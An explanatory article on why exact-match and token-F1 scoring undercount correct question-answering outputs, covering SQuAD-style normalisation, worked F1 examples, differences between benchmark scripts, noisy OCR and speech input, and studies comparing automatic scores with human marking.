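# Why exact match and token F1 under-score correct answers, and what noisy input does to the scores

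## How do exact match and token F1 score an answer?

Question answering systems answer questions asked in ordinary words, using either a passage that comes with the question or a large collection of text. Researchers evaluate a system on a test set, which is a list of questions, each with one or more stored answers that count as correct. These are called reference answers, and the system's answer is called the candidate. A short program compares each candidate with the references, scores it, and averages the scores over all the questions. Researchers report this average in papers and on leaderboards.

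Exact match (EM) and token F1 have been the dominant ways to score an answer. EM gives 1 if the candidate answer is the same string as a reference answer after some light cleaning, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many words the two answers share. Neither score takes meaning into account. *QUASAR* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017) used both scores to mark people on trivia questions, and the testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference was "zero". Losses like this make a system look worse than it is, and they may grow when the text has first been through a scanner or a speech recogniser.

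### The SQuAD recipe

Most scripts for exact match and token F1 derive from one benchmark, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Paid crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answer to each in the text, so every reference answer is a span, a run of words from the passage. Other workers highlighted at least two more answers to each question in the development and test sets, so those questions have at least three reference answers each.

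The official SQuAD script, which the AI company Hugging Face hosts online, first cleans the candidate and the references. This is normalisation, and it has four steps in a fixed order:

1. Put all letters in lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce every run of spaces to a single space and trim the ends.

The order of the steps matters in small ways. Step 2 removes the full stops from "10 a.m.", which leaves "10 am". If the script removed articles first, it would treat the "a" in "a.m." as an article and reduce "a.m." to "m".

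For exact match nothing remains but to check whether the cleaned candidate is identical to any cleaned reference. For token F1 the script splits each cleaned string at the spaces into tokens, which here are just words, and counts the words that the two have in common. A word that occurs twice in one answer and once in the other counts once. Then:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the candidate

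recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. A system that recited the whole passage would have perfect recall, but its precision and F1 would be close to zero. If the predicted and reference answers share no words, F1 is 0.

In one pair that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention, the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the candidate is "monsoon trough". Normalisation removes "the", which leaves four words in the reference, including both of the candidate's words. Precision is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0.

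When a question has several references, the script scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score. If another worker had highlighted "the monsoon trough", the same candidate would get full marks on both exact match and F1. The script then averages the scores over all questions, counting unanswered ones as 0, and multiplies by 100.

Token F1 ignores word order, so "man bites dog" scores 1.0 against "dog bites man". It is also symmetric, so swapping the candidate and the reference doesn't change the score, whether the candidate omitted words or added them.

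### Why researchers settled on them

The main attraction of automatic scoring was that it saved time. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (2000), Breck, Burger and colleagues argued that a developer who spends the day marking answers by hand has no time left to improve the system. They wanted a measure that anyone could run with little effort after each change.

Word counting was already in use by then. In 1999 Hirschman, Light and colleagues, in *Deep Read*, tested a program on reading exercises for American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6. They wanted scoring that was automatic, comparable with human results and free of extra work on answer keys, and one of their measures was word-level precision and recall against the publisher's key. For the question "What is the name of our national library?", the key was "Library of Congress", which has two content words because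 "of" is not counted. Their system could only return whole sentences, and the best one contained both words among seven, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 29%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is how token F1 is calculated, would be 0.44, but *Deep Read* reported precision and recall without combining them.

Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice worked on the question-answering contests of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST, in which human assessors judged the answers. In 2000 they warned that a program has great trouble telling whether a new answer differs from an already judged one in a way that affects its correctness (quoted in Bulian, Buck and colleagues, *Tomayto, Tomahto*, 2022). TREC gives the same warning on its web page for the contest data, *Question Answering Collections*, and explains that two systems very seldom return exactly the same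 string. TREC distributed answer patterns, templates that a correct string should match, but described them as only a partial solution.

SQuAD seemed to avoid most of this problem. Every answer is a span of one short passage, so a good system and a good reference will usually pick the same words and differ, if at all, over where to start and stop. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easier evaluation as a benefit of the format. That argument holds for systems that copy from the passage, but it is much weaker for systems that write answers in their own words and for questions whose references came from somewhere else. The scores were used in those settings anyway. Dhingra and colleagues adopted them for free-form trivia answers, conceding that they were far from perfect for the purpose but reasoning that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. The scores are still in use, and *BOS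 Summary* (November 2026) has the same cleaning steps and formulas.

### What people score

People do not get full marks on exact match or F1, even under the conditions that suit the two scores best. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second human answer to each SQuAD question against the other human answers, as if a system had produced it. On the test set, these answers got 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1.

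The people answering had the passage in front of them and were told to select the shortest span that answered the question, yet nearly a quarter of their answers failed exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to phrases that one person included and another left out, as with the monsoon trough, rather than to real disagreement about the answer. Scores also varied by answer type. On the development set, human F1 was 93.9 for dates, which leave little room for choice, and 82.4 for verb phrases.

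The human baseline slightly understates how well people do, because the answer being scored is removed from the references, which leaves a person one fewer reference to match than a system has. Still, the 23 points missing from the human exact-match score come mostly from the scoring method. Judging by that score alone, a system that scores 77 on SQuAD could be nearly perfect or could be wrong on one question in five.

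### Two ways to be wrong

A false rejection occurs when a scoring method marks a correct answer wrong or marks it down, and a false acceptance occurs when it marks a wrong answer right or gives it substantial credit. The acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the method accepts.

The monsoon trough answer was a false rejection under both scores, since exact match gave it 0 and F1 gave it only 0.67. Bulian and colleagues give an example of a false acceptance. The question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days, the reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain". The candidate's one word matches one of the reference's two, so F1 is again 0.67. F1 does not distinguish the two cases, even though the monsoon trough answer left out only unnecessary words and "rain" left out the word that made the answer true.

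Loosening a score makes it reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. Qaviar, the marking program that Breck and colleagues built, computed the recall of the answer key's content words and accepted any response above a set threshold. On 37,927 responses that TREC's assessors had already judged, Qaviar with a 25% threshold rejected 6.4% of the correct responses and accepted 6.6% of the wrong ones. By Breck and colleagues' counts, requiring every word in the key would have cut false acceptances to 1.7% but rejected 22% of the correct responses.

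Those figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the person who wrote the answer key had seen the TREC responses. Any false rejection rate also depends on someone's judgement of which answers are correct, and these figures are calculated as if the assessors were always right. Breck and colleagues reviewed 72 disagreements between Qaviar and the assessors and thought the assessor was arguably wrong in 7 of them, with another 27 too close to call.

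### The same answer under different scripts

"Exact match" sounds like a fixed quantity, but it depends on the normaliser. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions whose official script, in the copy that TensorFlow distributes, replaces punctuation with a space where SQuAD deletes it. VQA is a benchmark of questions about images, and its rules, which VQA's *Results Format Overview* lists, keep decimal points, colons and apostrophes, drop a comma between digits, and turn number words into digits. Applied to the same strings, the three produce this:

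| Answer as written | SQuAD | TriviaQA | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | 56000 | 56 000 | 56000 |
| 12.5 | 125 | 12 5 | 12.5 |
| Napoleon's | napoleons | napoleon s | napoleon's |
| ten | ten | ten | 10 |

Suppose the reference is "56000" and the candidate is "56,000". SQuAD's script and VQA's rules give full marks. TriviaQA's script gives 0 on both scores because it splits the candidate into "56" and "000", neither of which matches "56000". But SQuAD's script also treats "12.5" and "125" as identical, so it can accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. Punctuation handling affects F1 as well. Bulian and colleagues report an F1 of 0 for "Napoleon" against the reference "Napoleon's", while the same pair would get 0.67 under TriviaQA's script.

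Removing articles also causes scoring errors. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, used SQuAD's normaliser, which deletes the "A" from "vitamin A", so exact match could not distinguish "vitamin A" from "vitamin". Of the 911 reference answers, 67 contained a standalone "a". A reference that consisted only of "A" would normalise to an empty string, and SQuAD's script would give the candidate "A" an exact match of 1 but an F1 of 0. Other scripts handle this case. The one in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026), for example, gives full marks when both strings are empty.

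Scoring faults led Hugging Face to withdraw DROP, a test of arithmetic and counting over paragraphs, from its *Open LLM Leaderboard*. The leaderboard team found that most models were scoring below 10 out of 100 on it. DROP's normaliser rewrites anything it can read as a number in a standard form, so a reference "10" becomes "10.0". One cause of the low scores was that a model would write "10", then a line break, then more text. The script did not split at the line break, so it failed to recognise the 10 as a number and left it as "10", which did not match "10.0", and the correct answer scored zero. The software that ran the models also stopped them at the first full stop, which cut off every decimal answer at the decimal point.

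Papers also compute "F1" in different ways. *Rank4Gen* (2026) counts shared characters instead of words for Chinese, and it averages the scores over the references, whereas SQuAD takes the highest. An answer that equals one of three references and shares nothing with the other two gets 1.0 under SQuAD's rule and 0.33 under Rank4Gen's. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a benchmark in languages of West Asia and North Africa, computes F1 over byte positions in the source article, so the score depends on where the answer is rather than which words it contains. Two published scores are comparable only if the same script produced them, which is not always easy to check from the papers.

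### Noisy input

All of this happens with clean text. Noisy input is a question or source text that contains errors from scanning, speech recognition or typing. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text, and automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Both make substitution, deletion and insertion errors.

The usual measure of the damage is the character error rate (CER), which is the number of character edits needed to correct the text divided by the length of the correct text. If a scanner reads "modern" as "rnodern", correcting it takes one substitution and one deletion. The correct word has six letters, so the CER is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The rate can go above 1 when a system inserts many extra characters, because those add to the edits but not to the length of the correct text.

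Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) assembled test sets of old books and newspapers for *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*. The average character error rate (CER) ranged from 0.004 for German books to 0.099 for front pages of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, which were set in blackletter type. These figures ignore case and punctuation, and the organisers had removed documents with a CER above 0.15, so error rates in raw collections can be much higher.

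Speech researchers more often use the word error rate, the same calculation with words in place of characters. It has the same problem with normalisers. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, show that a widely used normaliser turns "10 a.m." into "10 a m" but leaves "10 am" alone, so a perfect transcript of a six-word sentence is scored as having two word errors. They also compared two correct transcripts of the same Polish parliamentary speeches, one with numbers in digits and the other in words, and found a word error rate above 2% between them.

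## Which correct answers lose marks, and why?

Scanning errors are only part of the trouble, because people word the same answer differently even when every letter is right. An invented example shows most of the ways this goes wrong. Suppose the minutes of a town council record that Mayor Mousson read out a report. The question is "Who read the report?" and the only reference answer is "Mayor Mousson". SQuAD's script gives six candidates these scores:

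| Candidate | Right? | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousson, Mayor | yes | 2 | 2 ÷ 2 | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mousson | yes | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Burgomaster Mousson | yes | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mayor Moussou | yes, misspelt | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The report was read by Mayor Mousson | yes | 2 | 2 ÷ 6 | 2 ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
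| Mayor Wyss | no | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

A shorter formula gives the same F1 scores. Write s for the number of shared words, c for the number of words in the candidate and r for the number in the reference. Precision is s ÷ c and recall is s ÷ r, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2s ÷ (c + r)

The full sentence has 6 tokens after the script drops "The", and it contains both tokens of the reference, so its F1 is (2 × 2) ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.5. "Mayor Wyss" has 2 tokens and shares one with the reference, so its F1 is (2 × 1) ÷ (2 + 2), also 0.5.

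Exact match gives all six answers 0, so it doesn't separate the five correct ones from the wrong one. F1 does better on the first two rows, but it gives a synonym, a misspelling, a full sentence and an outright error the same score. No pass mark separates the error from the correct answers, because 0.5 accepts "Mayor Wyss" and anything higher rejects three correct answers along with it. F1 is calculated from three counts, none of which depends on which word matched. "Mayor Wyss" therefore scores the same for matching a word that fits any mayor as "Burgomaster Mousson" does for matching the word that identifies the man.

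### Synonyms and other names

A candidate that shares no word with the reference gets 0 on both scores, even if it is correct. *What's in a Name?* (2021), a paper about adding aliases to reference answers, uses the example of a stadium that has had several names. If the reference is "Sun Life Stadium", "Pro Player Park" scores 0, although it is the same place. "Joe Robbie Stadium" gets a token F1 of 0.33, but only because it contains the word "stadium", so the name of a different stadium could score the same.

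People's names cause a milder form of the same problem. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* that exact match rejects "Lionel Andrés Messi", "Messi" and "Leo Messi" when the reference is "Lionel Messi". F1 gives them 0.8, 0.67 and 0.5, but it would also give 0.5 to the wrong answer "Lionel Richie".

A correct answer can also score 0 because it uses a synonym or a different form of a word. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search the web and answer questions. They compared the F1 scores of 1,176 answers with verdicts from Gemini Flash, a Google language model. They count "Through advertisements" as correct for "a commercial" and "Trojans" as correct for "the Trojan side", but both answers scored 0 on F1. "Trojans" doesn't match "Trojan" because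 SQuAD's script does not reduce words to their stems. "Boycott" scored 0 against "their nations boycotted games" for the same reason.

At least one zero on that list is arguably fair. For a question about who makes the decisions in an autocracy, the reference answer was "one person" and the candidate answer was "Autocrat". An examiner could reasonably reject "Autocrat" because it adds almost nothing to the question.

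Sometimes the reference and the candidate are different kinds of phrase. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether Tesla graduated from the university, where the reference is "no" and the candidate is "He never graduated from the university". The answers agree, but they share no words, so F1 is 0. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, notes that a "when" question can be answered with a year or an event, such as "During Super Bowl XXXI", and these have no words in common either.

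### Word order

Exact match penalises a different word order but F1 does not, although critics sometimes say that both do. "June 2, 1943" fails exact match against "2 June 1943" but gets a perfect F1, as does "Mousson, Mayor". Anyone who uses F1 alone can therefore rule out word order as a cause of false rejection.

F1 ignores word order, so it also accepts some wrong answers, such as "man bites dog" for "dog bites man". Wan and colleagues found a real case in an advanced mathematics question. The reference answer was 2ℤ, the even integers, and the agent answered ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, a group with only two elements. In typesetting code both consist of a "2", a "z" and the name of a font, so F1 was 1.00.

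More often the wrong answer shares most of the reference's small words. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about the commonly believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP", which is a different conjecture. Normalisation turns "co-NP" into "conp", so each answer has six words. They share "np", "is", "not", "equal" and "to", so F1 is 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83 (Bulian and colleagues print 0.84). Four of the five shared words would appear in almost any sentence denying that two things are equal.

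Negation is even worse, because a single word can often reverse an answer's meaning. Suppose the reference is "the treaty was not signed in 1815" and the candidate leaves out "not". After normalisation the candidate has five words and the reference has six, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

### Leaving something out

Whether a shorter answer is still correct depends on what it leaves out. Another of Bulian and colleagues' questions asks what types of teachers are retiring the most, and the reference is "secondary school teachers". The candidate "secondary school" is a complete answer, because it omits only "teachers", which is already in the question, but F1 gives it 0.8. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) has a similar question about how many albums the band Talking Heads had recorded by a certain date. The reference is "four albums", and "four" would get 0.67.

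"Rain" for "infrequent rain" also gets 0.67, and there the missing word matters. Bulian and colleagues' raters did not accept "June" as equivalent to "every June", which also scores 0.67. Nor did they accept "O notation" for "Big O notation", a standard way to describe how fast an algorithm's running time grows. That pair scores 0.8, the same as the harmless "secondary school". F1 measures how much of the reference is missing, but whether the missing part was needed depends on the question.

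Any score that counts shared words favours incomplete answers over paraphrases, because incomplete answers usually consist of the reference's own words. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) measured this with BLEU and METEOR, which come from machine translation, and ROUGE-L, a summarisation score that is close to token F1 except that the shared words must come in the same order. A language model wrote eight kinds of answers to school and college questions, and people who relabelled 1,638 of them mostly agreed with the intended labels. BLEU ranked a full paraphrase above a partial answer 36% of the time, METEOR 41% and ROUGE-L 23%, while guessing would be right half the time.

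Those percentages somewhat exaggerate how often a partial answer outscores a paraphrase, because Yotkova and colleagues counted ties as failures, including cases where both answers score 0. They did not test token F1, but it has the same weakness for the same reason.

### Adding something

Extra words lower F1 whether or not they improve the answer. When a candidate contains the whole reference, F1 is 2r ÷ (c + r), where c and r are the token counts of the candidate and the reference, so the score depends only on length. A ten-word answer containing a one-word reference scores 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18.

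Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people mark the answers of twelve systems, then sorted the correct answers that exact match had marked wrong into categories. In one category, the answer states the reference inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995", which gets an F1 of 0.25. Newer language models also add stock phrases. *PoTRE* (2026), a paper on a reasoning method for language models, reports that exact match marked "Option I" wrong where the reference was "I".

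Some additions make an answer more useful but lower its F1. One question in Bulian and colleagues' data asks what acquired condition results in immunodeficiency in humans. The reference is "HIV/AIDS", and the candidate adds "or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters accepted the candidate, but its F1 is 0.29. Another question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference is the single word "location", which explains little. The candidate specifies that the location is within the border region of several big floral regions, and it gets 0.17 under SQuAD's script. Bulian and colleagues report 0.14, the figure with the word "the" left in.

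F1 also penalizes a true addition as much as a false one of the same length. Li and colleagues cite a question asking which New Jersey county is home to the Aviation Hall of Fame, with "Bergen" as the reference and "Bergen county, New Jersey" as the candidate. The candidate scores 0.4, as would the false answer "Bergen county, New York".

Researchers also disagree about how to mark correct answers that include extra information. *SMILE* (2025), which proposes its own scoring method, told its annotators to accept a response that answers the question even if it includes other information, factual or not. In its example, the reference answer to a picture question is "Coca-Cola", and the response names the brand, then adds a sentence about worldwide sales and the number of flavours. That response's F1 would be 0.09. Li and colleagues, who adapted their rules from quiz competitions, say that irrelevant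 or inaccurate additions make an answer incorrect. Yotkova and colleagues separate correct answers with true additions from correct answers with false ones, and rank a partial answer between the two. Their distinction seems right for systems that write whole paragraphs, but it requires a marker who can check facts that the reference doesn't cover.

In one example, *PoTRE* counts "Aspergillosis" as correct and more specific than the reference, "Fungal infection". Aspergillosis is a fungal infection, but there are many others, and nothing in the reference shows that this was the right one.

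### Numbers, units and spelling

The two scores are least accurate here, in both directions, because a number or a name is usually one word and carries most of the meaning. These pairs come from Wan and colleagues, except the one on sea level, which is from Bulian and colleagues. The F1 scores are as published.

| Question about | Reference | Candidate | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a composer's date of birth | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
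| a director's birthday | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.67 |
| the illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| the length of a river | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 |
| which stanza of a poem | 2 | Second | yes | 0 |
| the leader of a wolf pack | akele | Akela | yes | 0 |
| the rise in sea level | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | yes | 0 |

Against the reference "2 June 1943", a candidate that gets only the day wrong has an F1 of 0.67. "June 1943" scores 0.8, but "1943" alone scores only 0.5, so F1 can give a false date a higher score than a true but vague one. This matters beyond evaluation because developers also use F1 as a training signal. Wan and colleagues first rewarded their agent with F1 and got better results when they replaced it with a language model's verdict.

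Some of the zeros in Wan and colleagues' list depend on the normaliser. They report 0 for "56,000" against "56000", which match under SQuAD's script but not under TriviaQA's. SQuAD's script would also give the river answer 0.5 instead of 0, because the numbers would match and only "km" and "kilometres" would differ. But no common normaliser converts centimetres to metres, so the sea-level answer gets 0 under all of them.

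Light cleaning also doesn't handle different ways of writing a value. *PoTRE* reports that exact match rejected "7/5" for "1.4". SQuAD's script would delete the slash and the decimal point, then compare "75" with "14". Approximate values also lose marks. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators accepted "about 3.99 degrees" alongside "3.97 degrees", but F1 for that pair is 0.4 because only the word "degrees" matches.

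Punctuation alone can make a correct answer lose marks. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, found that exact match had rejected "2-6" because one version had a hyphen and the other an en dash, which is a slightly longer line. SQuAD's script would also have rejected it, since it deletes hyphens but not en dashes. Exact match had also rejected "the entire limb" because the stored key was "entire_limb". SQuAD's script would turn that key into "entirelimb", which still doesn't match. *AusClinBench* changed nine questions of this kind to multiple choice, and the number of apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77.

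If the predicted and reference answers each have n words and a misspelling makes one word differ, F1 is (n − 1) ÷ n. A single wrong letter therefore lowers F1 to 0 for a one-word answer, 0.5 for a two-word answer and 0.9 for a ten-word answer. Errors in scanned or transcribed text are one source of misspellings, and they lower F1 most for short names and dates, which question writers prefer.

The same rule applies to wrong answers. "Mayor Moussou" and "Mayor Wyss" each differ from the reference in one word of two, and the wrong dates in the table each differ in one word of three. Since a word either matches or doesn't, a word with one wrong letter counts the same as a completely different word.

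Comparing letters would help, but it would not settle every case. "Akela" and "akele" differ by one letter, and so do "Laurel" and "Lauren". Wan and colleagues treat the first pair as a spelling variation, with the mistake in the reference, and the second as naming the wrong person. They are probably right, because Laurel is a real name, but a person has to know that to tell the two cases apart.

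### Why the direction of the comparison matters

Exact match and F1 are symmetric, but Bulian and colleagues argue that correctness is not, and they define answer equivalence accordingly. Given the question and the passage, a candidate can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
2. It adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous information.

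In the immunodeficiency question, the longer answer that also mentions medication meets both conditions when the reference is "HIV/AIDS". If the two are swapped, the candidate "HIV/AIDS" omits one of the causes in the reference and fails the first condition. F1 is 0.29 in both cases. Any symmetric score must give both cases the same mark, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

Removing material can also improve an answer. If the reference includes something irrelevant or misleading, a candidate that omits it deserves full credit under Bulian and colleagues' definition. The monsoon trough answer from SQuAD is close to this case, since the words it dropped were not essential. So a rule that accepts longer answers and rejects shorter ones would be too simple.

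### Why the question matters

Whether two strings are equivalent can depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question asks about types of teachers, but if it asked who had signed a petition, the replacement would change the answer from some teachers to an institution. In Li and colleagues' example about the location of the Eiffel Tower, "Europe" is wrong if the question asks for a country, where the answer is "France", but fine if it asks for a continent. In a less clear-cut example from *SMILE*, the reference is "man" and the candidate is "person", and annotators were told to mark the pair unclear because the candidate is not specific enough.

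Li and colleagues also show that a correct answer and a wrong one can get the same F1. "Joseph Biden" is correct when the reference is "Joe Biden", but it scores only 0.5. "2021" gets the same score against "Jan 20, 2021" as the date Biden became president, but it is wrong under their rules because a date has to be exact unless the question invites an approximation.

Sometimes a marker needs the passage as well as the question to recognise a correct answer. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the question asks who Tesla thought would run the world of the future. The reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees", which is correct because the passage shows that Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor for women. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and judged that only about 2 or 3% needed a close look at the passage. Whether an answer is correct can also depend on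 when it is marked. "4 months ago" was a correct substitute for "February 2022" as the date of the last Olympics, but only in June 2022.

### Correct, but not the stored answer

Some correct answers are not equivalent to the reference because the question has more than one answer. One of Kamalloo and colleagues' questions asks what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The reference is "Peking", and a system answered "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct. "Jicheng" might well fail under Bulian and colleagues' definition, since it doesn't contain the information in the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators accepted it because they weren't comparing it with the reference. They saw only the question and the answer, didn't know whether the answer was a reference, and could check it with a search engine.

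A marker who judges whether an answer is true will find more false rejections than one who judges whether it agrees with a stored answer. The gap is especially wide for open-ended questions. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) criticizes ROUGE for marking down the answer "Elevation" when the stored answer is "Relief", on a question that asks for one thing a topographic map shows. The paper calls the two terms equivalent in context, but a simpler explanation is that a topographic map shows both and the question asked for only one.

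Studies also differ on how much detail an answer needs. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the 50th star was added to the United States flag. Li and colleagues reject "2021" for Biden's inauguration, even though it also gives the right year. A year seems a sensible answer to the flag question and a slightly lazy one to the inauguration question, but it's hard to write a rule that separates the two cases.

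Li and colleagues collected disputed answers from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue was about a capital city on which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote a nineteenth-century encyclopedia entry. The stored answer was "Moscow", but a contestant said "Saint Petersburg". The judges eventually accepted the contestant's answer because Saint Petersburg was the Russian capital at the time.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues found a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose reference answer was "K'iche", when the correct answer is "Mestizos". Exact match and F1 both give "Mestizos" 0 and "K'iche" full marks.

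## How far below human marking do the scores fall?

Researchers measure how many correct answers the scores miss by having people mark the same answers and comparing the totals. Human marking gives totals from two to almost sixty points higher. The gap depends on which score is used, how many reference answers each question has, and how closely the system's style of answering resembles the references.

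### Answers copied from a passage

Bulian and colleagues had raters apply their definition of answer equivalence to SQuAD answers that had failed exact match. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate, and first said whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it met the definition's two conditions, and if it failed, whether it removed important information and whether it added anything misleading or excessive. Only candidates that met both conditions counted as equivalent. The 23,260 ratings cover 17,655 pairs of reference and candidate, and raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

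Better systems had a higher share of equivalent pairs. Every pair in the collection had failed exact match. That result was correct for 61% of the pairs from BiDAF, a 2016 reading system, but for only 41% of those from Luke, which led the SQuAD leaderboard at the time. A strong system makes few real mistakes, so most of its mismatches are differences in wording.

The table gives the full scores of three systems on SQuAD's development set. In the human column, an answer counts as correct if it matched a reference or raters found it equivalent to one.

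| System | EM | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Exact match is 7 to 12 points below human marking, and the gap looks bigger as a share of the errors. Luke was wrong on 10.2% of the questions by exact match and 3.2% by human marking, so about two-thirds of the answers you would read in an analysis of its exact-match errors were correct. For BiDAF the share was about 40%.

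F1 with all references comes within about 2.5 points of human marking. This makes it look more accurate than it is, because F1 marks down correct answers and gives marks to wrong ones, and these errors partly cancel in the total. It does much worse on individual answers, agreeing with the raters on only about 76% of the pairs when the pass mark was 0.5.

F1 also depends heavily on the number of references. The SQuAD development questions have three on average and at most six. When Bulian and colleagues scored each answer against a single reference, F1 fell by about 7.5 points for all three systems, which left it about 10 points below human marking. An extra reference can raise an answer's score but never lower it, so a benchmark with one reference per question will tend to understate its systems by more than SQuAD does. Writing more references helps but is expensive, and no list will cover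 every correct wording.

Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Evaluating question answering evaluation* that F1 is a reasonable measure when answers are spans of a passage, though not for every type of answer. The small gap on SQuAD fits that conclusion. Existing scores also did well on the free-form datasets of the time, but they did poorly when Chen and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones. They worried that such scores limit how complex a dataset researchers can build.

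### Answers to open questions

A system that has to find the answer itself, in a large collection of text or in its own memory, can word it in many more ways. The 2020 EfficientQA competition compared such systems. Kamalloo and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2021), who found that human marking raised the entries' scores by 23% on average and analysed 50 of the questions in detail.

Kamalloo and colleagues then did the same on a larger scale. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers, and collected 1,490 different answers from twelve systems. Two of them marked every answer. They disagreed on 202, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, and a third marker settled those. The team then added every accepted answer to the references and recomputed exact match, which gives the human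 column below. The last column, the acceptance rate of exact match, is the original exact match score divided by the human one.

| System | EM | F1 | Human marking | Acceptance rate of EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 45% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 78% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 69% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 74% |
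| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 73% |

Human marking raised the twelve systems' scores by 24 points on average over exact match. DPR, which copies its answers out of the passages it looks up, gained the least, 13 points. InstructGPT is an OpenAI language model that answered from memory, while the other systems looked up passages first. Without examples, it gained almost 59 points. F1 was closer to human marking than exact match was for every system, but it still scored InstructGPT without examples 44 points too low.

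A program that recognised every paraphrase would still reject many correct answers, because the reference does not contain the information needed to accept them. Kamalloo and colleagues found that only 50.3% of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected were paraphrases of the reference. Another 20.6% answered questions that have many correct answers. One such question asked for an example of a government monopoly, and the references did not include the United States Postal Service. In 15.0% the answer was more or less detailed than the reference, and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references.

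Wang and colleagues re-marked far more answers in 2023. They removed questions whose answers change over time and some with faulty references, then gave five systems 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They used exact match for DPR combined with FiD, a model that writes short answers. Exact match was unsuitable for the other four systems, which were chatbots and language models, so they counted those answers as correct if a reference appeared anywhere in them. Even with this looser rule, the string score was 10 to 17 points below human marking on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 points below on TriviaQA.

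One of the systems was text-davinci-003, which Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT. On Natural Questions it scored 50.7 under the looser rule and 65.5 by human marking. That gap is 15 points, compared with 59 under exact match in Kamalloo and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and markers, but it suggests that much of the loss under exact match came from the words around the answer.

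### Why wordy systems lose more

A system's exact match score is the product of two things:

exact match score = share of answers that are correct × acceptance rate

In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, the exact match score equals the accuracy under human marking times the share of correct answers that exact match accepts, because their human marking keeps every exact match as correct. InstructGPT without examples was right 71.4% of the time, and exact match accepted about 18% of those answers, for a score of about 12.6%. Only the accuracy has to do with knowledge, since the share accepted depends on style and falls quickly as answers get longer. A single extra word is enough to fail exact match.

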